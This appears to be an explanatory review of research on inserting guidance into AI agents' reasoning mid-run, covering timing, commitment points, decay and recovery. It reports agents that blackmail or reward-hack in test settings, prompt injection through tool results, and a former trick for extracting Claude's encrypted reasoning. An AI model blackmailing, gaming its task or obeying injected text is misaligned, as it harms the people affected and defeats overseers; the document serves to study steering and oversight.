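# Timing and Decay of Guidance Injected into AI Agents' Reasoning

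## What it means to inject guidance partway through an agent's run

An AI agent is a computer system that carries out a task by itself over many steps. It runs commands, reads files or searches the web, and chooses each step based on the result of the last. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines agents as "systems that can act autonomously". At the core of most current agents is a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. The model's choices depend on that text, so a person or program overseeing the agent can try to redirect it by adding text while it works.

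In a mid-trajectory intervention, an overseer adds text after the agent has started a task and before it has finished, to change what it does next. The trajectory is the full sequence of the agent's reasoning, actions and observations on that task. The overseer has to decide when to step in and needs some idea of how long the guidance will keep working.

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix a bug that makes invoices show the wrong tax. The project contains `tax.py`, which the program uses, and `tax_old.py`, a leftover that nothing uses. The agent opens both files, decides that the bug is in `tax_old.py` and starts editing there. The developer is watching and wants to redirect it.

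### Reasoning, action and observation

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, computing each from all the text before it, including its own output. A reasoning model first writes out intermediate steps, in which it may restate the problem, try an approach or drop one, and then writes its response. These steps are called the chain of thought, or reasoning trace. OpenAI's developer guide *Reasoning models* gives their length as a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens.

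If someone else adds a sentence to a model's chain of thought, it affects the next token in the same way as the sentences the model wrote, because nothing in the computation records who wrote which part of the text. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) demonstrates this with agents in small grid worlds rendered as text. When the researchers transplanted the opening of the reasoning from one decision into another and forced the agent to act, the action followed the transplanted text.

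An agent runs a model in a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop in Codex CLI, a coding agent from OpenAI that runs on the user's machine. A program called the harness sends the model a prompt, and the model replies with either a final message or a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool call, the harness runs it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model writes a final message, and a single user request can take hundreds of tool calls.

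The tool's output is called the observation. The cycle of reasoning, action and observation goes back to *ReAct* (2022), which noted that a thought, unlike an action, changes nothing outside the model and brings back no observation. This difference matters for timing because a correction that arrives while the agent is still reasoning about `tax_old.py` only has to change a plan. After the edit, the agent must also undo its work, and every later prompt contains the edit to the wrong file as part of the agent's own history. Many current models also reason again after each tool result, which *Thinking*, Anthropic's developer guide for the Claude models, calls interleaved thinking. One trajectory can therefore contain many separate chains of thought, and the mistake about the file can arise in any of them.

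### Three places where text can enter

An experimenter can add text to the reasoning itself by pausing generation, inserting a sentence and letting the model continue. If the agent has just written that it will change the rate in `tax_old.py`, the experimenter might add, in the model's first-person voice, "Wait, I should check which file the program imports." *Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* (2025) introduced the name "thinking intervention" for one version of this technique.

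Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, split the procedure into two calls to the model. The first takes the question and returns the reasoning up to a cut point, set as a fraction of the trace's full length. The second takes the question, the partial reasoning and the inserted text, and returns the rest of the reasoning with an answer. To find the 30% point of a trace, they first had to let the model finish it. Someone watching a live agent can't tell how much of the current reasoning is complete.

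The overseer can also send a user message between steps. GitHub's *Steering and queueing*, a guide for developers who build on the Copilot coding agent, explains that the harness holds the message until the next call to the model, then adds it to the conversation as a new user message. If the agent has already committed to editing `tax_old.py`, the developer's "use `tax.py` instead" takes effect only after that edit. On recent Claude models, the company running the agent can instead send a system message, which overrides the user's messages where they conflict. Anthropic's *Mid-conversation system messages and tool changes* allows a system message directly after a tool result, before the model's next turn.

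Finally, the harness can attach a note to the tool result. For example, it can add the line "No module imports `tax_old.py`." below the edit command's success message. The model reads the note just as it decides what to do about the edit, so the timing is good, but text in a tool result carries little authority. Tool results also include web pages and other people's files, which may contain prompt injection, hostile text written to look like an instruction. Anthropic has trained Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 to resist such text, and warns that, as a side effect, these two models can ignore even a genuine system message that comes straight after a tool result. The same sentence may therefore have quite different effects in different channels, and results from one channel need retesting before anyone relies on them in another.

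### What outsiders can do on closed models

The developer of a closed model keeps its parameters private and sells access through an API, an interface that lets a customer's program exchange text with the model. The customer's harness assembles the conversation, so any customer can send messages between steps or add notes to tool results, but customers cannot write into the model's reasoning. OpenAI withholds the raw reasoning tokens and offers a summary, along with an encrypted copy that the customer can pass back so that the model can continue from it. Google likewise returns encrypted signatures and, in *Thought Signatures*, tells customers to send them back exactly as received. Anthropic returns a summary at most, requires customers to pass reasoning back unmodified while the agent is using tools, and ignores any text that a customer writes into an empty reasoning block. Claude models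 from version 4.6 onwards also reject prefilled replies, an older technique in which the customer wrote the opening of the model's answer.

In 2026 Anthropic tightened these limits. *Preserved thinking*, a notice to customers, introduced a check on whether the instructions, tools and messages before a block of reasoning still match those that produced it. If they don't, the API returns an error, unless the customer has chosen to let it drop the reasoning. The check covers all API accounts on Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, and newer accounts on several other models. Anthropic added it to prevent distillation, which here means the unauthorised use of Claude's output to train another model. By editing the conversation before an encrypted block of reasoning, a user could get Claude to decrypt and print that reasoning. An overseer's new guidance therefore belongs at the end of the conversation,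 because inserting it into an earlier turn now causes an error or the loss of the reasoning that came after.

Experimenters who want to write inside the reasoning therefore mostly use open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Someone who runs the model can stop it at any token and add any text. Wu and colleagues tested five open-weight families but could not test closed models the same way, because the APIs do not support interrupting the model mid-reasoning. For GPT-5.4-Mini, they approximated the procedure by having the model reason in a visible field of its answer. Reading the reasoning is easier than writing in it. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) lists DeepSeek, Qwen and Mistral as providers whose APIs returned raw reasoning in March 2026.

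This skews the evidence toward smaller models, because the strongest models are closed. Two of the three models in the main results of Wu and colleagues, Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, have roughly 8 and 20 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. For the most part, only a frontier model's developer can test whether it would respond in the same way to a sentence in its reasoning.

### Measuring the effect of an insertion

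The effect of an insertion at step *t* after lag *k* is the probability of the target behaviour at step *t + k* with the insertion, minus the probability of that behaviour at the same step without it:

E(t, k) = P(target behaviour at step t + k, with the insertion at step t) − P(target behaviour at step t + k, without it)

A step here is one round of reasoning, action and observation. Experiments on a single chain of thought count the lag in tokens instead.

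In a made-up example, a researcher runs the coding agent to step 4, where it is about to edit the wrong file, and makes 200 copies of that state. She inserts a message about `tax.py` in 100 copies and leaves the other 100 unchanged. The target behaviour is working on `tax.py`. At step 5, 80 of the runs with the message and 30 of the runs without it are working on that file, so E(4, 1) = 0.80 − 0.30 = 0.50. At step 14, the counts are 62 and 50, so E(4, 10) = 0.62 − 0.50 = 0.12.

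In this invented example, the effect has shrunk by 0.38. Of that, 0.18 comes from agents that had the message and drifted away from the right file, and 0.20 comes from agents that found `tax.py` without help. Researchers who tracked only the runs with the message would miss the second part and credit the message with corrections that the agents were going to make anyway.

### Three meanings of decay

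The word "decay" can refer to any of three patterns, which call for different responses from an overseer.

| Term | What varies | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Position | The insertion comes later in the run, with the same lag | A correction at step 20 does less than the same correction at step 4 |
| Fading | The measurement comes later, after the same single insertion | A correction at step 4 changes step 5 but hardly changes step 14 |
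| Habituation | The agent has already received the same prompt several times | The fifth reminder to check the file does less than the first |

If the problem is where the guidance is inserted, the overseer should insert it earlier. Late guidance may arrive after the agent has settled on an action. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* found that decisions sharpen around a commitment point, the earliest point in the reasoning after which the preferred action no longer changes.

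Developers can respond to fading in the opposite way, by repeating the message. The harness normally sends the whole history with every call, so the message is still there word for word, but its share of the prompt shrinks as the run goes on. In some systems the text itself disappears. Bolin describes compaction, in which the harness replaces an overlong conversation with a shorter version, and Anthropic lets developers mark a reminder so that the model stops receiving it after the next user message or tool result.

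Repeating guidance may counter its fading, but it could also cause habituation. GitHub warns that several steering messages in quick succession can degrade the agent's work, and suggests aborting the turn when the change of direction is large. This is practical advice, not an experimental result, and the degradation could just as well come from confusion between conflicting instructions as from habituation.

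The patterns are easy to confuse in an experiment. A fifth reminder comes later in the run than a first one, so it may be weaker because of its position rather than because of repetition. Comparing it with the first reminder given to another agent at the same late step would separate the two effects. In a single reasoning trace judged by its final answer, moving an insertion later also moves it closer to the answer. Wu and colleagues varied the cut point from 10% to 90% of the trace and found that accuracy fell most when new information came late. Fading probably doesn't explain those losses, because the late updates were followed by the least reasoning.

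### Backfire and faithfulness

An insertion backfires when the outcome is worse than the same agent would have reached without it. Suppose the agent reads the message about `tax.py`, edits both files and breaks the program. The message has backfired only if the agent would otherwise have done better, perhaps by running the tests, seeing no change and finding the right file unaided. The developer sees only the run with the message. A researcher can rerun the agent many times from the same step, with and without the message, and compare success rates. If success is the target behaviour, E is negative when the message backfires on average. Even when E is positive, the message can still have made some individual runs worse.

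Faithfulness is the degree to which the written reasoning reflects what caused the answer or action. Suppose the note on the tool result makes the agent switch to `tax.py`, but the agent writes in its chain of thought that it switched because the file has a more recent date. The explanation is unfaithful even though the action is right, and an overseer who searched the reasoning for signs that the note had worked would find none. When guidance is inserted into the reasoning itself, the trace contains a sentence that the experimenter wrote, which is not evidence of what the model would have thought. Tests of faithfulness also need readable reasoning. *Lie to Me* (2026) used several types of hint on 12 models that return their reasoning, whereas Anthropic's customers see only a summary written by a different model.

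### Why human studies are a useful comparison

Health researchers have studied the timing of prompts for much longer, using phone programmes called just-in-time adaptive interventions and signs that point people to the stairs. They too want to know when to prompt and whether repetition weakens the response. Some of their trials randomise each prompt, which yields the same kind of difference in probability as the formula above. They also study receptivity, a person's momentary ability and willingness to take in and use a prompt. An agent that has not yet passed its commitment point may be in a comparable state, though that is a guess.

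Agents may not respond to prompts the way people do. People forget prompts, resent them, and carry their experience of them from one week to the next. A model keeps nothing from one run to the next unless someone stores it, and within a run the prompt usually stays in its context verbatim. People and agents might therefore show the same decline in response by the tenth message for unrelated reasons. Whether the human findings apply to agents is an open question, but researchers can test it directly by returning an agent to its exact state before a prompt and running it again without the prompt, which no trial can do with a person.

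## Inserting a sentence at different points in one reasoning trace

Suppose the coding agent writes a thousand tokens of reasoning before it chooses a file to edit. An experimenter could add "Wait, I should check which file the program imports" after the first hundred tokens or after the first nine hundred, and compare what the agent does. As Wu and colleagues do, she cuts a finished trace at a chosen fraction of its length and adds the sentence there. In a control copy, she adds nothing or an irrelevant sentence. She then makes the model answer immediately or lets it continue reasoning from the altered text.

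She forces an answer by closing the reasoning and appending a phrase that leaves only the answer to fill in. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026), Scalena, Candussio and colleagues used "Therefore, the final answer is" for maths problems. The model's next-token probabilities then show which answer is most likely at that point. Repeating this after every sentence of an unaltered trace shows how those probabilities change as the reasoning proceeds.

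If the model continues instead, the experimenter usually samples several continuations and scores their final answers. This is closer to what an overseer cares about, but a later insertion also leaves less reasoning before the answer, so the effects of position and lag are hard to separate. Researchers can also examine the text around the insertion. *Thought Branches* (2025) sorts the model's immediate response into no effect, acknowledgement (the model mentions the sentence but keeps its course) and plan shift. It examines only 128 characters on either side of the insertion, which is too little to show whether a shift lasts.

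### Where the preferred action settles

*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (October 2026) applies the forced-answer method to an agent that chooses actions. The researchers put gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, in a 9 × 9 grid where it must fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The input at each step shows the whole grid and whether the model holds the key, but none of its earlier moves. The model typically reasons for about 1,500 tokens, then moves up, down, left or right.

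The researchers forced a choice at up to 80 points in each trace, usually 20 tokens apart, across 1,276 decisions. If a(k) is the action the model prefers at point k, the commitment point, after which this preference no longer changes, is

k* = min { k : a(j) = a(k) for every j ≥ k }

The median commitment point came 49% of the way through the trace, with a median of 524 tokens of reasoning remaining. Over the first tenth of the trace, the model gave the action it eventually took an average probability of 0.35, not far above the 0.25 expected from random guessing. Over the final quarter, the average was 0.92.

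The commitment point can be identified only from a complete trace, because the preference switched six times on average before that point. Even when the eventual action already had a probability above 0.9, there was a 9% chance of at least one more switch. The median position of the commitment point was 0.32 in the shortest quarter of traces and 0.60 in the longest. Decisions to go right settled earlier than decisions to go down (0.39 against 0.61), probably because the model favored going right before it began reasoning.

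Scalena and colleagues instead tested three open-weight models on maths, logic and science questions, and defined the commitment boundary differently, as the sentence that produces the largest single jump in the model's confidence. For gpt-oss-20b, the boundary fell between 43% and 68% of the way through the trace, depending on the task, which is consistent with the 49% from the grid world. For Google's gemma-4-26B-A4B-it, it fell between 13% and 23%.

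Scalena and colleagues found that the transition in gpt-oss-20b was abrupt, with the largest jump typically 4.6 times the size of the next largest, whereas the grid-world researchers describe a gradual sharpening. Some of this disagreement may come from averaging, because traces that each jump at a different place produce a smooth average curve. Averaging can't explain all of it, though, since the grid-world preferences also switched back and forth within single traces.

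Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, found that the timing depends on how hard the question is. They forced answers from two larger models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS 120B. On MMLU-Redux, whose multiple-choice questions mostly test recall, the forced answer usually matched the model's final answer from the start of the reasoning. On GPQA-Diamond, whose questions cover graduate-level science, forced answers started near chance and improved gradually. Scalena and colleagues concluded that the model family matters more than the difficulty, but they had discarded every question that the model could answer without reasoning. This removed the easy recall questions behind much of the difference that Boppana and colleagues saw.

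Text after the boundary still has some influence on the answer. Scalena and colleagues altered a share of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on competition maths problems and then forced an answer. The model kept its original answer in 61% of runs when they altered 20% of the numbers before the boundary, and in 95% when they altered 20% of those after it. When they altered 50%, the figures were 27% and 72%. The comparison is not quite even, because in the first condition they also deleted everything after the boundary, while in the second the model could still read its intact derivation. Still, altering half the numbers in the later text, which the researchers call epiphenomenal, changed the answer in 28% of runs.

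An overseer who runs the model herself may be able to detect commitment as it happens. Scalena and colleagues trained a small classifier on the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally for each token. On maths problems like those in its training data, the classifier flagged the boundary in gpt-oss-20b within two sentences in 92% of traces and fired too early in 6%. On less familiar tasks it fired too early in up to 21% of traces, depending on the model.

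### The gap between belief and action

The grid-world results suggest that when an agent settles on an action has little to do with when it gets its picture of the situation right. While the model reasoned, the researchers also asked it in separate queries whether there were walls around it, whether it held the key and whether the door was open. Only 14 of the 682 changes in its preferred action coincided with any of these answers becoming right or wrong. In three decisions the agent walked into a wall although the model, when asked, correctly reported that the way was blocked.

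To measure this mismatch, the researchers estimated two things. They trained classifiers on the activations to decode the model's belief about the state, and they used inverse reinforcement learning, which infers what an agent values from the choices it makes, to assign a value to each state. The belief-action gap is then the value that the agent gives up by not taking the best action under its own belief:

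R = max over actions a of E[value of a] − E[value of the action taken]

Both expectations are over the states the agent might be in, according to the decoded belief. Averaged over 3,194 decisions, R fell from 0.467 before reasoning to 0.268 after. The decoded belief also became vaguer, and on grid states not seen in training, the classifier's accuracy at naming the agent's exact cell dropped from 35% to 13%. The reasoning seems to have improved how the agent turned information into action, but not the information itself. These estimates are rough, since the inferred values predicted only 45% of the agent's moves after reasoning.

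If an agent already has the relevant fact but doesn't act on it, an overseer may achieve more by inserting a sentence that names the action than by repeating the fact. This is a guess, because the researchers inserted only sentences that named an action and neutral ones.

### One sentence against a forming preference

The researchers chose 240 cut points, 40 in each of six bands based on the probability the model gave at that point to the action it eventually took. At each cut, they inserted a sentence in the model's own voice that proposed a double-check and continued with "Looking at the grid again, the correct move here is" and the model's second choice at that moment. They then forced the model to answer. The main analysis covers the 201 cuts where the inserted action differed from the one the model would have taken without the insertion.

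| Probability of the eventual action at the cut | Forced choice switches to the named action |
|---|---|
| Below 0.70 | 100% |
| 0.70 to 0.85 | 92.5% |
| 0.85 to 0.95 | 90.0% |
| 0.95 or more | 62.5% |

A neutral sentence of similar form changed the preferred action in 9.6% of cuts, so most of the effect comes from what the sentence asserts rather than from the interruption. A sentence endorsing the model's current first choice raised the average probability of that choice from 0.757 to 0.989.

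In the bottom row of the table, where the probability is 0.95 or more, the model would rarely have changed its preference if left alone, yet a single unsupported sentence reversed the forced choice in most cases. An overseer can therefore use the commitment point to judge when an undisturbed trace stops changing, but intervening after that point can still change the outcome.

Confidence rises as the trace goes on, so the table alone can't show whether sentences inserted late have less effect because the model is more confident or because of their position. The researchers report rank correlations, which range from −1 to 1, of −0.421 between a sentence's effect and confidence, −0.436 between effect and position, and 0.538 between confidence and position. With position held constant, the correlation between effect and confidence shrinks to −0.175 (p = 0.013).

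The study doesn't report a correlation for position with confidence held constant. The standard formula, applied to the three published correlations, gives about −0.27. This is only approximate, since the same formula gives −0.25 for confidence with position held constant, while the researchers report −0.175. The three correlations may come from slightly different sets of cuts. Still, there is no sign that position matters only because confidence rises along the trace, and position may well matter more than confidence.

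In the transplant experiment, the researchers took the first 10%, 50% or 90% of the reasoning from one decision and placed it under the grid from another decision, where the model had originally chosen a different move. Unlike with single sentences, the cut position made almost no difference. In the forced choice, the move from the transplanted reasoning had an average probability of between 0.60 and 0.67, and the move originally chosen for the grid had between 0.13 and 0.17.

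The result for the 10% cut is odd because the eventual action has a probability of only about 0.35 that early in an ordinary trace. The opening of a trace apparently had more influence under the wrong grid than under its own. The way the researchers selected pairs might explain this, but they do not discuss it. They also tried to undo the transplant by appending an instruction to disregard the mismatched reasoning, but this changed the forced choice in only 5.8% of cases and produced the intended action in 1%. An overseer therefore can't count on cancelling a bad line of reasoning by telling the model to ignore it.

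Editing the model's activations directly had much less effect than editing its text. The researchers edited activations at the last 12 tokens before the forced answer, where a classifier could detect fairly well how decided the model was. Adding a direction associated with a target action produced that action in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as for a random direction of equal size. Replacing a small component of the activations with the corresponding component from another trace never produced the intended action, but replacing the activations for all 12 tokens produced it in 20.8% of cases. The researchers note that they tried only certain layers and kinds of edit. A better edit to the same tokens might still work.

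### What a forced answer leaves out

A forced answer shows what the model would do if it had to stop reasoning at that point. The real agent would have kept reasoning, and after reading that the correct move is left, it might have checked the grid again, found a wall there and dropped the idea. The grid-world researchers did not let the model continue after the inserted sentence, so the 100% in the top row of the table only shows that the model's immediate answer switched. Nobody knows how many of those switches would have lasted until the agent acted. Scalena and colleagues add that the appended phrase is itself an intervention, because it pushes the model to commit to an answer it might have kept questioning.

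The bias probably depends on the kind of guidance. Forced answers overstate the effect of a sentence that asserts a conclusion, because the model has no chance to check it. They also miss the effect of a sentence that prompts more thought. For example, "Wait, I should check which file the program imports" names no file, so it can help only through the reasoning that follows.

Each prompt in the grid world also shows only the current grid, so neither the inserted sentence nor the reasoning around it carries over to the next move. A coding agent's next prompt, by contrast, would contain the edit it had just made. Scalena and colleagues did not test agents, and they caution that a commitment boundary may take a different form in agents or not exist.

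### Letting the model continue

Some of these gaps close when the model continues reasoning after the insertion. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026), von Recum, Girrbach and Akata ran this experiment on nine open-weight models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, using maths, science and logic problems that all nine could solve. They cut each correct trace at 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of its length, applied one of seven changes at the cut, and sampled eight continuations, producing 2.9 million continuations in total.

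Two of the changes were meant to be harmless. One added a correct next step written by another model, and the other paraphrased all the reasoning so far. Two more added noise, either random characters or a paragraph from Wikipedia. The other three were hostile and added a wrong next step, an invented mathematical fact, or the start of a train of thought about an unrelated topic.

The models mostly recovered. For most combinations of model and change, a majority of continuations were still correct on nearly all problems. Early changes did more damage than late ones, and the damage was greatest in the smallest model. The model that continued the trace mattered more than the model that started it. When QwQ-32B, one of the strongest of the nine, took over damaged traces from the weakest model, a majority of its answers were correct on about 97% of problems. When the weakest model took over from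 QwQ-32B, the figure was 67%.

The researchers then inserted a wrong step up to five times in a row at the 30% point of the logic problems, with a paragraph of the model's own reasoning in between. Accuracy in the smallest model fell from 63% after one wrong step to 46% after five, while QwQ-32B's fell only from 99.8% to 99.1%. Most of the smallest model's drop came with the second wrong step, and later ones added little. This could be habituation, but it could equally be that the problems a model still solves after one wrong step are the easier ones.

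### Doubt phrases

After an insertion, the models often wrote something like "Wait, no, that's not quite right" and returned to the problem. Von Recum and colleagues used a language model to label whether each of the next 20 sentences expressed doubt, and checked its labels against those of four human annotators. About 15% of sentences in undisturbed reasoning express doubt. This share rose sharply after noise and hostile changes, rose a little after a correct step from another model, and returned to normal within about five sentences. The share was slightly higher in traces that later reached the right answer.

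Paraphrasing had the opposite effect. It removed the hedges and self-checks, and the models continued in the same assured style, with only about 8% of sentences expressing doubt. It also caused the most consistent loss of accuracy, even though it was meant to preserve the content. In seven of the nine models, it shortened the reasoning by 22% to 62%. The researchers take this as evidence that doubt helps models recover. But lost content could explain part of the drop in accuracy, because a separate model judged 2% to 8% of the paraphrases not equivalent to the originals.

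A better test is to add doubt and see whether accuracy improves. The researchers appended the word "Wait" after each change on the logic problems. The table shows the resulting gain, in percentage points, in the share of problems with a majority of correct answers. It also shows how much extra reasoning the models wrote after a change when "Wait" was not added. All figures are averages over the nine models.

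| Cut point | Gain from "Wait" after an unrelated thought | Gain from "Wait" after a wrong step | Extra length after Wikipedia text | Extra length after a wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20.5 | 0.9 | 236% | 41% |
| 30% | 10.9 | 0.6 | 218% | 54% |
| 50% | 8.0 | 0.7 | 226% | 63% |
| 70% | 6.6 | 0.9 | 227% | 63% |
| 90% | 6.7 | 0.6 | 239% | 68% |

Inserting "Wait" after an unrelated thought helped three times as much 10% of the way through the reasoning trace as it did 90% of the way through. Averaged over all seven changes, the gain from "Wait" was largest at the 10% point in eight of the nine models. After a wrong step, "Wait" hardly helped at any of the points tested, most likely because the models already recovered from nearly all wrong steps without it.

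Recovery takes extra reasoning. Wikipedia text more than tripled the length of the reasoning wherever it appeared, while wrong steps added more length when they came later. Phi-4-reasoning-plus inflates these averages because its reasoning grew to about five times the original length even after a correct step. In the other eight models, a wrong step added between 9% and 32% to the length.

The doubt phrases appear to reflect the model's state somewhat. In DeepSeek-R1, Boppana and colleagues found backtracking, sudden realisations and reconsiderations about half as often in traces where the model's activations pointed confidently to one answer throughout. But they found no consistent order between these phrases and shifts in the model's internal preference. The phrases came before a shift in some settings and after it in others, and the pattern changed with the size of the window they examined.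 A "wait" in the trace is therefore weak evidence that the preferred answer is about to change.

### Unhelpful thoughts at the very start

In an earlier study, *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025), Yang, Lee and colleagues reached a much more pessimistic conclusion about recovery. They inserted misleading text before the model had written any reasoning of its own. The text was empty rambling, thoughts about a different question, thoughts about a subtly altered version of the question, or a flawed solution that ended in a wrong answer. They tested models from three families, ranging from 7 to 70 billion parameters. Accuracy fell for every type of text, and in the worst case the model lost 92% of its original accuracy.

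When asked, the models could usually recognise these thoughts as unhelpful, apart from the flawed solutions, but they failed to use that ability while reasoning. The researchers read 30 cases in which the 70-billion-parameter model failed after a short irrelevant thought, and in 28 of them it carried on with the wrong topic. In 29 of the 30, the model stopped at some point to check itself, but it checked a detail of the irrelevant problem without detecting that it was answering the wrong question. So a doubt phrase is not enough for recovery, because the check it introduces also has to return to the original task.

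When the injected text was a flawed solution or a full-length thought about an altered question, adding "But wait, let me think again" after it raised accuracy by 15 to 34 percentage points, but only to about half its normal level at best. An instruction in the prompt to look for mistakes had almost no effect. Larger models also handled short irrelevant thoughts less well than smaller models did, the reverse of what von Recum and colleagues found for their changes overall.

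Differences in design could explain the conflict. Von Recum and colleagues inserted a single sentence of unrelated thought after the model had completed at least about a tenth of a correct solution, and they kept only problems that every model could solve. Yang and colleagues injected much longer passages, always at the start, so the model had no work of its own to return to. EXAONE-Deep-32B, one of several models in both studies, was among the most robust to repeated wrong steps, but unrelated thoughts disrupted it badly in both experiments. The type of text therefore matters as well as the amount. Because Yang and colleagues didn't vary the position, their study can't show how much of the damage came from it.

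### Steering a feature for a single token

He, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models*, tested timing by changing a model's activations instead of inserting text. They looked for features (recurring patterns in the activations) that become stronger when a model is prompted to reason step by step. They then told Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer primary-school maths questions directly, and boosted one of these features while the model wrote a single token.

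Boosting the feature at the first token raised accuracy from 24.5% to 73.3%, close to the 79.3% that the model reached with a step-by-step prompt. When the researchers boosted it even slightly later, the gain dropped sharply, and it soon approached zero with further delay. The effect weakened more gradually when they boosted ten features together. One example shows how such a small edit can have a large effect. The boost made "Let", which typically opens an explanation, the most likely first token, in place of answers such as a number or a dollar sign, and the model then continued from that opening.

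This may also explain why the activation edits in the grid world had so little effect. Those edits came just before a forced answer, when there was no further text to influence, and they were meant to produce one particular action, whereas He and colleagues only needed the model to start explaining. Their timing result rests on limited evidence, though. When the model is told to answer directly, some responses end after about three tokens, which leaves nothing for a late edit to change.

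### Does earlier text move the outcome more?

Most of these results fit the idea that text inserted earlier changes the outcome more, for better or worse, but the evidence for harm is much stronger than the evidence for help. Von Recum and colleagues started with correct traces, which an insertion could only make worse, and "Wait" mainly repaired damage done just before it. The grid-world experiments measured whether the inserted sentences changed the choice, not whether the new choice was better. He and colleagues did improve the outcome, but by editing activations in a model instructed not to reason. A direct test would insert the same correct hint at several positions in traces heading for a wrong answer, then let the model continue.

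The transplant experiment does not fit the claim, since long passages from another trace had about the same effect wherever the trace was cut. The extra length does not fit either, since it was no smaller after late insertions than after early ones. The claim is safest for the effect of short insertions on the final answer or action, and it does not extend to how much reasoning it takes to get there.

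Early text may have more effect for two reasons. A late sentence has less reasoning left in which to take effect, and it follows more text that already supports a particular answer. The forced-answer experiment rules out the first explanation, because no reasoning followed any of the inserted sentences and late ones were still weaker. The damage from early errors also suggests the second explanation. A model given an error 10% of the way through has the most time to correct it, yet it fails more often than a model given one at 90%, when the solution is nearly complete. The accuracy losses that Wu and colleagues saw from late updates are also compatible with this explanation, if the model had largely settled on an answer to the old problem by then.

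If the accumulated text makes a model harder to correct, an overseer needs to know how far the model has committed, and the fraction of the trace completed is a poor guide to that. A correction inserted 30% of the way through would typically come before the commitment boundary in gpt-oss-20b and after it in gemma-4-26B-A4B-it.

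## Comparing ways to insert steering text into reasoning

An overseer who inserts text into a model's reasoning usually can't tell whether the model has passed its commitment point, so she needs another way to decide where the text should go. She could put one sentence at the start, wait for a warning sign and respond to it, or repeat the sentence throughout the trace without monitoring it. She must also choose whether to write the sentence herself or have the model regenerate its own text until it contains what she wants. Researchers have tried all of these, and some of their results conflict.

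### One sentence at the start

*Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* mostly used the simplest rule, which was to insert a short first-person sentence right after the marker that opens the reasoning and let the model continue from there. If the user wanted an itinerary without commas, the sentence was "I should ensure the answer does not use any commas." The researchers also tested a reminder with the same content in the user's prompt to separate the effect of the wording from that of its location.

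The table shows the percentage of answers that met every constraint on IFEval, a benchmark of about 500 prompts with constraints that a program can check.

| Model | Plain prompt | Reminder in prompt | Sentence in reasoning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Qwen-7B | 55.1 | 61.0 | 61.0 | 62.9 |
| R1-Qwen-14B | 70.4 | 72.8 | 75.4 | 74.3 |
| R1-Qwen-32B | 70.4 | 75.2 | 77.1 | 77.6 |
| QwQ-32B | 79.3 | 81.3 | 82.3 | 82.4 |
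| R1-Llama-8B | 56.6 | 62.9 | 65.4 | 66.2 |
| R1-Llama-70B | 79.9 | 82.1 | 80.4 | 82.4 |

Putting the sentence in the reasoning worked better than the plain prompt in all six models. It worked better than the reminder in only four, by at most 2.6 points, and worse in the largest model. In five models, restating the constraint in the prompt would have produced most of the gain.

Location mattered more on SEP, a benchmark that hides an unrelated instruction inside a document the model is working on. R1-Qwen-32B ignored the hidden instruction in 35% of cases with a plain prompt, 46% with a reminder in the prompt, 50% with a sentence inserted in the reasoning, and 66% with both. But for QwQ-32B, the reminder alone (36%) did better than the sentence alone (31%).

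The largest gains came on harmful requests. The R1 models refused fewer than 20% of these with a plain prompt, and a general sentence about being a respectful and honest assistant raised the refusal rate by about 40 percentage points. Moving the sentence to the middle or end of the reasoning weakened its effect. With a reminder also in the prompt, R1-Qwen-32B refused about 70% of harmful requests when the sentence came first and about 50% when it came later. Its compliance with harmless requests rose from about 96% to 98%, so the later placement made the model less cautious with both kinds of request.

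The researchers attribute the advantage of putting steering text in the reasoning rather than the prompt to attention, the weights that determine how much each new token draws on each earlier one. In their attention maps, later reasoning puts little weight on a safety sentence in the prompt and much more on a nearly identical sentence inside the reasoning. This evidence is thin, since it comes from one question, one model (R1-Qwen-14B) and that model's final layer. The model also wrote different reasoning in the two cases, and reasoning about safety would naturally draw on a safety sentence, whatever led the model to that topic.

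### Detected phrases, random positions and regeneration

In 2026, another group of researchers tested whether it helps to wait for a warning sign before editing a model's reasoning. They compared three ways of making the edits while the model is still writing.

In targeted substitution, a program scans for listed phrases. When one appears, the program cuts the text there, adds a replacement that the researchers wrote beforehand, and lets the model continue. In random insertion, the program adds the same text after each word with a small fixed probability, so that insertions are on average about 10% of the trace apart. In regeneration, the program scans for the listed phrases and, when one appears, has the model try again from just before it, up to ten times, until the phrase no longer appears.

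Substitution and random insertion are off-policy because the model did not write the added text and probably would not have. Regeneration is on-policy because the model still writes every word.

The researchers tried the three methods in five settings. In the blackmail setting, DeepSeek R1 acts as an agent that has an opportunity to blackmail someone, and a run counts as a success if the agent doesn't do so. The program checked for words such as "leverage" and "pressure". Random insertion prevented blackmail more often than targeted substitution did, and regeneration had little effect no matter how many times the researchers allowed it. They found the same pattern in most of the other settings, and random insertion still helped after they had optimised the prompt.

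Targeted substitution performed best only in the reward-hacking setting, where the model can score well without doing the task properly. In that setting, the program watched for the name of a file of expected outputs and for the word "cheat". The researchers suggest that these phrases predicted the unwanted behaviour better than the phrases they chose for other settings. For example, an agent reading company email can write "pressure" for many innocent reasons.

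In another setting, the researchers tested whether edits could overturn a refusal, but the model usually refused so early that there was hardly any reasoning to edit. They also had a language model classify 30 runs in which targeted substitution had failed. It attributed 83% of the failures to the detector missing a passage that was phrased differently, and the other 17% to the final answer not following the edited reasoning.

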